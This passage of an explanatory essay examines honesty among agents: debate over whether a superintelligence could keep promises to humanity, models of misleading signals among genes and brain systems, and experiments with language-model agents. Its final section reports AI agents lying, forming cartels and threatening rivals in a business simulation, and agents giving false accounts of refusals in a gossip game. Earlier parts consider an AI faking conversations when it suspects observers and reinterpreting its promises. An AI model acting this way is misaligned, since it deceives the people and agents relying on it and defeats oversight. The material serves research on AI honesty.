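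Kaarel thinks honesty is easy to choose and fairly common among people. He thinks the ability to commit is rarer, especially if the promise has to last through a million years of growth and learning. He guesses that fewer than 100,000 people alive today could make and keep such a promise, and perhaps fewer than 100. But he thinks an honourable mind would still be far easier to find than one that shared human values in detail.

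In the comments, a reader called TsviBT made the same objection as the used-car example. It would be more natural, because more profitable, for an agent to be honest only with minds that can tell whether it is honest. Kaarel replied with an argument that does not depend on being readable by everyone:

1. An agent benefits from offers, including offers from those who cannot read it. It would therefore like everyone to know that it will treat them honourably even if they cannot read it.
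2. It also needs to think and plan with its peers, which becomes difficult if they lie to each other about how they would act.
3. It therefore has a reason not to make such a claim falsely, and the way to make it truthfully is to be honourable to those who cannot read it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from honesty among peers to honesty towards outsiders, because a group whose members never lie to each other can still plan openly to deceive someone else. Kaarel concedes that an agent might sometimes be honest within its own community, tell outsiders something false and get away with it. His argument is stronger if outsiders can listen to what the peers say among themselves, as he imagines people doing with simulated societies of AI systems that do not know anyone is watching. But it would still depend on a kind of reading, of the agents' conversations instead of their minds. If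 the agents suspected that someone was looking for honourable minds, they would have a reason to fake the conversations too.

TsviBT doubts that an agent's claim to be honourable would mean much, even if it were sincere. He argues that honouring commitments is much easier among agents of similar ability and character, so such agents might sincerely say they are honourable to everyone but be wrong about how they would treat very different minds. He thinks the human kind of honour is natural only for minds with quite limited abilities, because more capable ones could make commitments that others can verify without having to reshape their character.

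### Parfit's hitchhiker

Both sides refer to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller without money is stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if he will pay when they reach a cash machine, and the driver can tell from the traveller's face whether he will. Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller and the payment is 100. Once in town, he would save 100 by refusing to pay. But if he is someone who would refuse, the driver leaves him in the desert.

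| Driver | Traveller who would pay gets | Traveller who would not pay gets |
|---|---|---|
| Can tell who will pay | 900 | 0 |
| Cannot tell and takes everyone | 900 | 1,000 |
| Cannot tell and takes nobody | 0 | 0 |

Being someone who will pay helps a passenger only if the driver's decision depends on it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares people to a driver who cannot tell whether the passenger will pay. A superintelligence that later concluded that people would have released any AI, whatever it was going to do, would see no reason to give them anything in return.

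TsviBT raises a similar doubt about Kaarel's plan. The driver in the story has to be very good at judging what the traveller will do, and people are not good at judging this about an alien mind. Kaarel replies that people could get closer to the driver's ability to tell, and he shows how by changing the story a step at a time. The driver might study the traveller's face through binoculars before deciding whether to approach. Or he might use a directional microphone to hear the traveller talking to himself about what he would do in such situations, and so judge him by his honest thinking aloud instead of his face. A driver who made mistakes could pass by anyone whose intentions were unclear, provided that enough other travellers needed help.

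Kaarel and TsviBT also disagree about what happens between making the promise and keeping it. An AI that grew far more capable in that time would be like a traveller who became a different person on the way to town. Even if the driver judged the man in the desert correctly, the driver might still know little about the man at the cash machine.

Kaarel thinks a mind might become less honourable in two ways as it grows. It might stop being honest in new dealings with those who cannot read it, or it might abandon promises it has already made. He thinks abandoning old promises is less likely, and only that would threaten his plan. Even then the plan might work, because the AI might not need to become that capable to do what it had promised. TsviBT still considers it quite likely that a growing mind would abandon old promises, because he thinks a wiser agent should abandon some of them. He gives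 the example of a promise to an imagined species that eats its own babies. He argues that other reasonable agents would not hold it against anyone who broke the promise if doing so would save many of the babies.

Whether the traveller feels bound by his promise may also depend on who caused his situation. The driver did not strand him, but an AI might hold people responsible for the position it was in when it promised, particularly if they would have switched it off for refusing. Kaarel acknowledges that some otherwise honest agents might feel free to lie under such pressure, while others might refuse the deal.

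### Keeping a value that no longer pays

A powerful agent may keep valuing honesty after honesty stops being useful to it. Suppose a scout dislikes telling a lie as much as losing 10 units, and expects 100 opportunities to gain 4 units by lying safely. If it removed the dislike from its own mind, it would gain 400 units. But it would then tell 100 lies, which by its present values is as bad as losing 1,000 units. It therefore has a good reason to keep the dislike, even though nobody will ever trust or distrust it again.

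The result is different if the scout only dislikes the guilt it feels after lying. If it removed the guilt, it would have no reason to give up the gain of 400. A scout that only wanted to think of itself as honest could also lie and then erase the memory. An agent's honesty gives it a reason to refuse such changes only if it cares about whether it lies, not about how lying feels.

A genuine value for honesty can also be too weak to prevent a lie. If the scout could gain 1,000 from one lie, its dislike of lying would not stop it, and most people's honesty seems to have a similar limit. The promise in Kaarel's plan would leave half of the universe to humanity, so an AI could gain that half by breaking the promise. Its honesty would have to withstand a far larger temptation than any experiment has tested.

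Kaarel adds that an agent may never be certain that it no longer needs to be trusted. It might later want to live with others who would treat it worse for having broken its word, or it might be living in a simulation whose makers are looking for honourable agents. Suppose it would gain 4 by breaking a promise, but there is a 1% chance that someone is watching who would reward a kept promise with 1,000. It then expects to gain 10 by keeping its word. But this only makes honesty profitable again, and the agent would expect to gain more by breaking its promise if it thought hidden observers were just as likely to reward betrayal.

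### Keeping the value but changing its meaning

An agent may keep a value and still change its mind about what the value requires. Natural selection gave people tastes that once helped them survive and reproduce, and those tastes now lead them to eat ice cream. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts something similar for an AI trained to keep deals. As a superintelligence, it might still have a preference connected with promises, but it would satisfy that preference in some strange way that did people no good.

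Kaarel also sees that much depends on how the AI interprets its promise. People might ask an AI to prevent the development of other dangerous AI systems for a thousand years while disrupting human life as little as possible. They would probably get some of it wrong if they spelled out exactly what this meant, but if they left it vague, the AI would have to decide what counts as disruption in circumstances nobody had foreseen. He hopes an honourable AI would try to work out what the promise was meant to achieve.

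Wiser judgement and convenient reinterpretation can be hard to tell apart. TsviBT reports that he once went back on a major commitment after rethinking what commitments are for. He believes he was right and that the people he would want to cooperate with would agree if they knew enough about it. An AI that broke its promise to people might sincerely give the same explanation.

A rule against lying leaves less room for reinterpretation than a promise does. To follow it, an agent needs to know what it believes and how its listener will understand its words. It can still mislead people with true statements, as Mary misled John about her former boyfriend, or avoid learning something it would rather not have to admit. But it doesn't have to settle what is good for humanity over the next thousand years. A superintelligence might therefore never lie yet come to understand its promises in a way that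 the people who accepted them would not recognise.

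## Honesty between the parts of one mind

A subagent is a part of a larger agent that has its own information, aims or choices. Biologists and economists have built models in which parts of one body or brain gain by misleading the rest, and people speak of lying to themselves. This is surprising because agents whose interests coincide have no reason to lie to each other, so honesty should matter least inside a single agent, whose parts live or die together.

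### Parts that share a payoff

The economic theory of teams began with Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), which studied teams first because they are a particularly simple form of organisation. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with Marschak, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

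Suppose the scout and its partner are two parts of one animal. One part sees the size of a find, anything from 0 to 1, and the other prepares the matching amount of effort. Each part's loss is the square of any mismatch. If the nerve between them can carry only two signals, the best code uses one for finds below one half and the other for finds above it, and the second part responds with 0.25 or 0.75. The average loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. When the scout wanted 0.1 more help than its partner wanted to give, two signals left the partner with an average loss of 0.031. The two parts of one animal do better with the same number of signals because the same dividing line is best for both.

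The second part can still make mistakes, because finds of 0.05 and 0.45 produce the same signal and fog can mislead the first part. Team theory therefore deals with who should know what and who should decide what. It doesn't need a theory of honesty, because a false signal would harm the part that sent it as much as the part that received it.

### When a part gains by misleading the rest

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered what changes when the members of an organisation have aims of their own. In his example, the head of a conglomerate makes decisions that affect all its divisions, relying on what the division managers report. A manager who cares only about his own division may gain by sending the head false information.

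A simple condition shows when a part will do this. Suppose that a false report gains the part g and costs the whole L, and that the part bears a share s of that loss. The part gains by lying if g is greater than sL. With g at 2 and L at 10:

| Share of the loss that the part bears (s) | What the part loses | Net gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −3 |
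| 1 | 10 | −8 |

The part has no reason to lie if s is at least 0.2. If several parts share losses equally, s falls as their number grows. With 20 parts, each bears a twentieth of the loss, so a lie that gains 2 for one part benefits that part unless the whole loses at least 40. Honesty is an issue only if a part has partly separate stakes and knows something that the rest cannot see. If the head could inspect every division, a false report would change nothing.

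An organisation can remove the temptation to lie by how it pays people. Groves points out that a manager whose only variable income is a share of the whole firm's profit will want to maximise that profit, however small his share, because he has no private gain to weigh against it. The drawback is that one manager's mistake lowers everyone's pay.

Groves also found rules under which managers keep their own division's profit and still report accurately, without the head needing to know more. Suppose two divisions want the same machine, worth 3 to the first and 5 to the second, and the head gives it to whichever reports the higher value. The first manager could claim 6 and get it. Now suppose the head also pays each manager whatever the other division reports gaining from the decision. The first manager gets 3 if his division has the machine and 5 if the other has it, so he has no reason to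 exaggerate. Claiming 6 would lose him 2, the same amount the two divisions would lose together, as if s were 1.

### Genes with different stakes

Most genes in a body benefit equally from its success. Each has an even chance of entering any given sperm or egg, so it can spread only if the body reproduces. *Genes in Conflict* (2006), by the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers, describes many exceptions. One stretch of a mouse chromosome, the t haplotype, reaches about 90% of a male carrier's offspring instead of half, although mice that inherit two copies often die before birth or are sterile.

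Even genes that obey the lottery of inheritance can benefit from different outcomes, because an animal's maternal and paternal relatives are different individuals. In Edge's *Genomic Imprinting*, the biologist David Haig describes his interest in conflicts between "different agents within the self" and the internal politics that result. Genomic imprinting means that a gene behaves differently depending on which parent it came from. In *Parental antagonism, relatedness asymmetries, and genomic imprinting* (1997), Haig calculated relatedness separately for the two copies of a gene to explain how imprinting could evolve.

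This reasoning follows the share-of-loss condition. Suppose that a fetus can draw extra nourishment that improves its own prospects by 2 and reduces those of its mother's later children by 10 in total. A gene from its mother has an even chance of being in each of those children, so s is 0.5. The gene's share of the loss is then 5, which exceeds the gain of 2, so selection favours restraint. A gene from its father can be in the later children only if they have the same father. If none of them have the same father, s is 0 and selection favours taking the nourishment. If a fraction p of them have the same father, s is p/2, so selection favours restraint for both genes when p is above 40%.

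The genes IGF2 and H19 fit this pattern. According to *Mental Health, Mitochondria, and the Battle of the Sexes*, normally only the father's copy of IGF2, which increases fetal growth, is active, while only the mother's copy of H19, which restricts growth, is active. At least 228 human genes are imprinted.

Genes and growth hormones can't lie, because they neither believe nor describe anything. The closest parallel is exaggeration. Suppose that 10 units of a growth factor would be best for the spread of a gene's paternal copy and 6 for the maternal copy, and that each copy now produces 4. Selection favours paternal copies that produce more and maternal copies that produce less, until the maternal copy produces nothing and the paternal copy produces all 10. Biologists call this the "loudest voice prevails" principle, as *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* explains. Selection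 never favours an accurate signal at any stage of this conflict.

*Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* lists traits in which biologists have predicted such conflicts, including pregnancy, sleep and language. Biologists think the escalation usually stops only when it damages other traits intolerably. Haig and Trivers have also suggested that imprinted genes, many of which are active in the brain, cause some of the inner conflict people feel. This is speculative because, although conflict between genes is well established, genes could have opposing effects on the size of a brain region without producing two parties inside the mind.

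### Brain systems that compete for resources

The economics paper *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models the brain as an organisation. In the model, a person does several tasks at once, each with a different brain system, and a coordinator in the prefrontal cortex divides a limited supply of oxygen and glucose among the systems. Only the system doing a task has information about how much it needs. Each system is built to do its own task well and loses nothing when the others do badly.

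Groves's payments cannot help here, because the coordinator has nothing to hand out except the resources themselves. It can still choose a rule for dividing them. Suppose two systems share 10 units, and the first needs 4 while the second needs 8. If the coordinator divided the supply in proportion to requests, the second system would get 6.7 units if it asked for what it needs, but 8 if it asked for 16. The first could exaggerate too.

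Alonso and colleagues showed that the best rule guarantees each system a minimum and gives it more only if another system leaves part of its own minimum unused. If two systems are guaranteed 5 each and the first needs only 4, it takes 4 and the second gets the remaining 6. The second would still get 6 if it asked for 16, and the first has no use for more than 4. The rule reduces g to zero rather than raising s, so neither system gains by exaggerating, even though neither bears any of the other's loss.

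This makes the brain as a whole perform worse. If losses grow with the square of each shortfall, a coordinator that knew both needs would give the systems 3 and 7, leaving each 1 unit short, for a total loss of 2. Under the rule, the first system gets all it needs and the second is 2 short, for a total loss of 4. The model therefore predicts that people will do easy tasks flawlessly and hard ones less well, and Alonso and colleagues point out that this would not happen if the coordinator knew every system's needs. They report that experiments on people doing two tasks at once match the prediction. But many other theories would probably also predict that people do better on easy tasks, so the match is weak evidence that brain systems hold private information.

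The requests in this model are also physical. A system's request for more glucose is made by using up what it has, and Alonso and colleagues show that the coordinator can apply the best rule by detecting only which systems run out.

*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models a conflict between a system that cares mostly about the present and one that looks further ahead but has less information. Suppose that an evening out is worth either 10 or 4 to the short-sighted system, which alone knows which, and that it will leave the person worse off by 6 later. The far-sighted system wants to allow only the evenings worth 10. If it asked, the short-sighted system would always answer "10". But it can demand extra work first. If the work subtracts 5 from the short-sighted system's payoff, that system will agree only when the evening is worth 10. Brocas and Carrillo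 found that the far-sighted system does best to link consumption to work in this way in every period. The work is a costly signal, like education in Spence's model. When the conflict comes instead from one system overvaluing tempting things, a cap on consumption works better.

Natural selection acts on whole animals, but it need not remove conflicts between the parts of a mind. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, found mathematically that when physiology limits what a decision-making system can do, the best possible system may contain "selfish" agents in conflict with each other, even if it serves a single purpose. For example, one part that can track only danger and another that can track only hunger may serve the animal better than two parts that each track everything badly. So parts that survive or die together may still have different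 aims, and a system with such parts may need some protection against misleading signals.

### A person's record with herself

The parts of a person can also be the same person at different times. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, argued in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that people discount rewards steeply at first and then more gradually as the delay grows. In a simple version, a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose an evening's rest is worth 5 that evening, while an evening's work is worth 8 the day after. A day in advance, a student values the rest at 2.5 and the work at about 2.7, so she plans to work. When the evening comes, the rest is worth 5 and the work only 4, so she rests. In the terms used above, she gains 5 by breaking her plan and gives the loss of 8 only half its weight.

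She keeps her plan to work if she thinks tonight's choice will decide later ones. Ten evenings of work are worth 16.2 to her now, and ten of rest are worth 14.6. With these numbers, treating five evenings as one choice is enough to make work worth more. Ainslie thought people resist temptation this way, by treating each lapse as a precedent, so that a person who rests tonight has less reason to believe she will work tomorrow. Her successive selves are like players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

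Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole formalized this idea in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). In their model, people forget how strong past temptations felt but remember what they did, so they judge their own willpower by their record. A lapse lowers their confidence and makes later restraint seem less worthwhile. The record helps only if they read it honestly. If the student can always persuade herself that last night was an exception, a lapse won't lower her confidence, and she loses the fear of that loss as a reason to keep working.

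Strict rules help because they leave less room for excuses. A person can easily check later whether she followed "always work on weekdays", but not whether she followed "rest only when exhausted". Bénabou and Tirole found that, for the same reason, people may adopt rules that are too strict, and they connect this with miserliness and compulsive work.

Alonso and colleagues place this work in a wider literature on people who know themselves imperfectly. Some of that literature describes people who choose actions partly for what they will infer about themselves from those actions, which economists call self-signalling. Some of the people who reported a six in the die-roll game may have been self-signalling.

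### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more convincingly. A liar may look nervous or contradict herself. Someone who believes what she says avoids both, has less to keep in mind, and may get a lighter punishment if others find out she was wrong.

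This complicates team theory, in which accurate information never harms parts with shared interests because they can always ignore it. Other people respond to what a person believes, so the person as a whole may gain if the part that talks never hears certain facts. Suppose that the scout's memory somehow stores "east" whenever a false report of "east" would pay. The scout then says what it believes, so it is honest, though it isn't truthful. A partner that could read the scout's beliefs would find that it does expect food in the east, so the partner would have to examine how the scout came to believe this. Evans and colleagues warned of the same problem in AI systems, which they called "strategic delusion".

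Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Participants took a difficult test, and half then learned they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, all participants privately estimated how they had done. Those who knew about the money were significantly more overconfident. The experimenters then gave participants partly random feedback, and those who became more confident by luck were more persuasive.

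In *Self-Deception Facilitates Interpersonal Persuasion* (2017), Megan Smith, Trivers and von Hippel studied how people might come to hold convenient beliefs. They recruited 306 people online to watch videos of a man called Mark and then write about him, with a bonus for persuasive writing. Some had to make Mark seem likeable, some had to make him seem unlikeable, and the rest wrote what they thought. Participants could stop watching whenever they liked. Some saw Mark behave well in the early videos and badly in the later ones, and others saw the reverse. People who had to praise Mark stopped sooner if the good behaviour came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing.

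One experiment supports the theory's claim that people become more confident when they expect to persuade, and the other supports its claim that believing something makes them more persuasive. Neither shows that self-deception evolved for this purpose. One objection to the theory is that people are bad at detecting lies even when the speaker knows they are lying. At the rates that Bond and DePaulo found, a speaker who came to believe a lie would make listeners only 8 percentage points more likely to accept it. If being believed is worth 4, as it was to the scout, self-deception gains the speaker 0.32 on average, so it benefits the speaker only if worse decisions based on the false belief lose less than that. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies, because the lies matter little and listeners cannot ask questions.

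Another objection is that the people in these experiments need not have lied to themselves. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) that self-deception is usually just biased thinking, in which no part of the person holds the true belief. Someone who turns off the videos early does not know what the rest of them show. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim (1979) looked for cases where a person held both the true belief and the false one, and found that people who failed to recognise recordings of their own voice sometimes still showed their usual skin response to it. But a person can sweat at a familiar sound without believing that the voice is their own. By the definition of a lie used so far, most self-deception is closer to a failure to look than to one part of the mind lying to another.

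### Minds as coalitions

Some theorists think that any capable agent is a coalition of smaller ones. *Why Subagents?* gives a mathematical reason to consider this view. Suppose someone likes pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms best and plain pizza least, but won't trade a pizza with only one of the toppings for a pizza with only the other. No single scale of value describes her, because on such a scale one topping would be worth more or both would be worth the same. Her preferences are exactly those of a committee of two in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and both must approve any change. The argument extends to any consistent preferences over a finite number of options, though some need a larger committee.

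The result shows that a committee could make the same choices as the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent contains a committee. Honesty also has no use in such a committee, because its members only approve or reject changes they can all see.

In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), Richard Ngo looks for a single theory that would describe agents of every size, from parts of a mind to whole societies, as coalitions of subagents with their own goals. A coalition could choose between options by adding up how strongly each subagent prefers them. But if one part prefers resting by 3 points and another prefers working by 5, the first can get its way by claiming 6. Ngo therefore proposes that coalitions need incentive-compatible procedures, under which each part does best by reporting its preferences honestly.

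Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a vote has at least three possible results, voters may rank them in any order, and chance plays no role, then someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences unless one voter decides everything. Groves avoids this problem by using payments. The brain model avoids it because each system's only preference is for an amount as close as possible to what it needs. Ngo's proposal, which is still a research programme, would need a similar solution for minds in general.

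Internal markets are a possible solution for beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which simple programs bet against each other. A mind could give its parts influence in the same way. Suppose that two parts start with equal influence, and that each part's influence is multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then rescaled so that the total stays the same. If one part says that the food is in the east with 90% probability and the other says 50%, the first part's influence changes as follows:

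| What happens | Influence of the part that said 90% |
|---|---|
| Food in the east once | 64% |
| Food in the east five times running | 95% |
| Food in the west once | 17% |

If the first part had exaggerated by saying 99%, finding the food in the west once would have reduced its influence to 2%. The arrangement is a scoring rule that rewards parts with influence, and over many rounds a part's influence grows fastest if it reports the probability it believes.

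A market works less well if the parts care about the decision. A part that wants to go east may accept a loss of influence to get there, as the scout might accept a smaller payment to mislead its partner. Markets also cannot settle reports that no outcome will test, such as how much a part would have enjoyed an option the mind rejected.

Another proposal is that minds select subagents for trustworthiness. Suppose a part whose aim is to find food creates another part to search the east valley. If news arrives of food nearby, the searching part should stop, but if searching the valley is its only aim, it has a reason to hide the news or fight the decision. The first part could prevent this by supervising closely, or by using only parts that value honesty and cooperation. But if it picks parts by their record, it can't tell these from parts that behave well only while they expect supervision.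 It needs some way to see what the other parts value, as the scout's partner did.

### Whether the parts are agents

Most parts of a mind are not agents, though all these proposals assume they are. The retina sends the same signal regardless of how the rest of the brain will use it. It can malfunction, but it has no incentives that a rule could correct. The share-of-loss condition applies only to parts that can change their reports, within a lifetime or over generations, in response to how those reports affect them.

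*From dual systems to dual function* criticises theories that divide a person into an impulsive system and a reflective one. It argues that these theories do not meet the standards of causal explanation, and that the two labels describe different functions of the brain rather than separate physical structures. If so, the conflict between the student who plans and the student who rests may be real even though no two parts of her brain are bargaining.

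Game theory can describe things that are not agents. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* treats brain regions as players and points to game theory's success in behavioural ecology, where animals need not reason about their strategies. But that success depends on natural selection, and a brain region that obtains extra glucose does not leave more offspring than its neighbours.

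A region can still gain or lose territory within one brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, argues that neurons are "micro-agents". He points out that when two fingers could not move separately, the brain areas serving them shrank, leaving room for other uses, and later recovered. In people blindfolded for eight weeks, the visual cortex starts to respond to touch. Neurons that compete for work have something like interests of their own. But they would not necessarily gain by sending false signals, since neurons whose signals were useless to the rest of the brain might lose their place.

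The case for treating a part as an agent is stronger when the part has its own way of spreading, as a gene does, or its own memory and plans, as a person's self on a given day does.

### Enforced accuracy or a value

The scout's partner has to deal with the scout as it is, but whatever shaped the parts of a mind also shaped the rules they work under. Selection or a designer can often make false reports useless, as in the brain model, which limits what each system can claim. The parts will then report accurately without valuing honesty. Where the models of genes and brains support honesty at all, they support this form of it.

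A value for honesty could still work better than rules where rules block many useful actions. Suppose an unsupervised part would lie in one round out of five, and each lie would reduce the whole's payoff by 10, an average loss of 2 a round. Supervision that prevented every lie but also blocked useful actions worth 3 a round would not be worthwhile. Replacing the part with one that never lies would prevent the full loss of 2. Even if one replacement in ten were no better than the original, the average loss would fall to 0.2. A value for honesty is therefore most useful in capable parts with a wide range of actions, which are also the parts that most resemble whole agents.

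Honesty with oneself is harder for a whole person to enforce, because she must enforce it on herself and may gain by not doing so. A distaste for lying does not protect her from self-deception, since she can believe everything she says. The people who had to praise Mark could have formed a fairer opinion of him only by watching the remaining videos. To do that, they would have had to care about how they formed their beliefs as well as about stating them honestly.

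## Honesty among many AI agents

Systems made of many AI agents fall somewhere between a society and a single mind. The agents may all be copies of one language model, but each has its own task and sees different information, so each depends on what the others tell it.

People who think about AI safety disagree about whether training such agents together would make them honest. Sceptics argue that honesty spread among humans because groups benefited when their members could make binding commitments or when lying put the liar at a disadvantage. They say a single system trained to please human raters faces no such pressure, because the raters hardly change in response to it. They expect deception to work better than honesty when an AI deals with people, and probably also among AI systems, unless something selects for groups that cooperate.

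Optimists reply that training many agents together might create the pressure to be honest. They add that human deceit also came from group life, so it is unclear whether a system trained alone would be more or less deceptive. Selection can also favour bad behaviour, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists selection pressures among the risk factors in systems of many agents.

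### What the training would have to reward

Each side could be right about a different kind of training. Suppose developers train many copies of one model on the scout's game. A scout that lies gains an extra 4, while its partner loses 3 instead of gaining 3, so the lie costs the partner 6. Whether lying becomes more common depends on what the training rewards:

| What the scout is rewarded for | How a lie changes its reward | Result |
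|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff in one meeting | +4 | lying spreads |
| Its own payoff minus its partner's | +10 | lying spreads faster |
| Both payoffs added together | −2 | honesty spreads |
| Its own payoff over many meetings with a partner that remembers | −8 | honesty spreads |

The last row assumes that every lie is discovered and that d is 0.8, so the scout loses a future worth 12. It also assumes that the training carries an agent's record from one meeting to the next. If each meeting starts with new names and empty memories, the last row becomes the same as the first.

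Natural selection favours helping relatives that carry the same genes, but training often doesn't favour honesty among copies of a model, even though they are more alike than siblings. This is because it often credits each copy only with its own reward. It then strengthens the lie that gained the sender 4 and separately teaches receivers to be suspicious.

Selection between populations would favor honesty. If developers trained several populations and kept the most successful one, a population of honest scouts and trusting partners would beat one in which nobody believed anybody. A liar would still do best within the honest population, so selection between populations would have to be strong enough to outweigh that advantage.

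Human raters can also discourage lying, but only if they catch enough lies. Suppose a false answer earns 1 point more than an honest one if the rater misses it and 3 points less if the rater catches it. Training then favours honesty only if raters catch more than a quarter of false answers. The sceptics' claim about fixed human audiences is therefore strongest for questions that raters cannot check.

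In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects different kinds of training to cause different problems. Agents trained only to cooperate may defer to each other too readily. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions to a joint task may claim credit for work they did not do. Agents trained to compete may learn to exploit others.

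Anderson's example of the last problem is Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic, Claude's developer, added training to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed this training combined with some business-specific training. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. This evidence comes from one developer, but it suggests that training agents to protect themselves from exploitation can also lead them to exploit others.

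### An experiment with public gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip could sustain cooperation among language-model agents told to care only about their own payoffs. In the main experiment, nine agents played 36 rounds. In each round, one agent could give up 1 unit so that another gained 5. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could benefit from giving only through indirect reciprocity.

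After each decision, the recipient published a message about the donor, in a tone that could range from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read all past messages. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, running each version five times, and compared the results with games in which nobody could gossip. The figures show how often donors gave:

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, d = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
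|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |

In the first two columns, the agents read in the prompt that d was 0.99 and that the game would continue indefinitely. With these payoffs, giving can benefit the giver only if d is at least 0.2. The first four models, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, mostly gave when giving could benefit them and refused when it could not. GPT-4o Mini almost always gave when there was gossip, even when it would have done better to refuse.

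Gossip had less effect in a more complicated game where agents decided how much to invest with each other. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite invested nothing even with gossip. But in a simulated market, sellers using DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner made high-quality products 11% of the time without reviews and 99% of the time with them.

### Whether the gossip was honest

Recipients usually praised donors that gave and were more negative about those that refused, but some of their messages were false. In one, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. In another, an agent using Qwen3 accused a donor of refusing when the donor had given, and urged others not to help it. Both agents had just received correct information about what the donors did, so they were either lying or confused, and we can't tell which from the messages alone.

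Recipients had little reason to lie in the game. Each was close to what Wu and colleagues call a stranger, with no friends or rivals and no chance of meeting the donor again. Gossip might be less reliable among agents that compete for the same partners.

Donors had a stronger motive to lie in another version of the game, in which they could publish their own account of what they had done. Zhu and colleagues report how often these accounts were true. If donors that gave always said so, the figures also imply how often donors that refused admitted it:

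| Model | Donors gave | Accounts were true | Refusals admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | no refusals |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | about half |
| GPT-4o Mini | 92% | 91% | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 73% | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 22% | 49% | 35% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | none |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 36% | 36% |

The figures in the last column are rough, especially for o4-mini and GPT-4o Mini, which seldom refused. But they show why a high rate of true accounts can mislead. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's accounts were all true because it had no refusals to hide, so the experiment did not test whether it would admit one.

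One donor using Qwen3 explained why it lied. It expected the recipient to contradict it, but thought other agents would not know whom to believe because neither had a record yet. The lie gained it nothing, because all the agents using that model refused to give, so none of them earned anything.

Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always refused, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, these two still earned less than the ordinary agents, which compared the messages with their own experience and gave less to agents that had refused them.

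The agents also benefited from already knowing a language. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no stated meaning, donors using o4-mini gave 20% of the time. When the prompt defined 1 as approval, they gave 99% of the time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned human ideas about reputation from the text they were trained on. The set-up also avoided two problems that weaken gossip elsewhere, since all agents saw the same messages and none could change its name.

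### Calculating a reputation and valuing one

The prompts told agents to maximise their own long-run payoff and pointed out that gossip might affect how others treated them. The models did not change during the experiment. The results therefore show that some models can work out when a good reputation is worth having, but not that gossip would lead them to value honesty for its own sake.

The results from games with a known last round support this reading. All four reasoning models almost completely stopped giving once they knew when the game would end, as the opportunist in the board's post did in his final term. GPT-4o Mini looks more like an agent that really prefers to cooperate, though it may have failed to notice that refusing would benefit it. It also seems not to have admitted its few refusals.

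To test whether agents come to value honesty, researchers would have to let success in one game determine which agents play the next, or adjust the models according to the results, then remove the gossip and see whether the agents stayed honest. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) came closer to this by letting strategies evolve culturally from one generation of agents to the next. According to Zhu and colleagues, cooperation emerged in that study but depended on favourable starting conditions, and the agents had central access to information about each other's past behaviour. The study also looked at whether agents gave rather than whether they told the truth.

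### Which reports agents believe

Honest agents can still do badly if they believe liars or ignore each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on both problems.

In the first, a Claude model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each told it part of the truth, but one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody warned the model that a scout might lie, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

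Newer models generally coped better. As the scout lied more often, the strongest model, Mythos 5, stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. This kind of check works only if the scouts' reports overlap and the honest scouts do not all make the same mistake.

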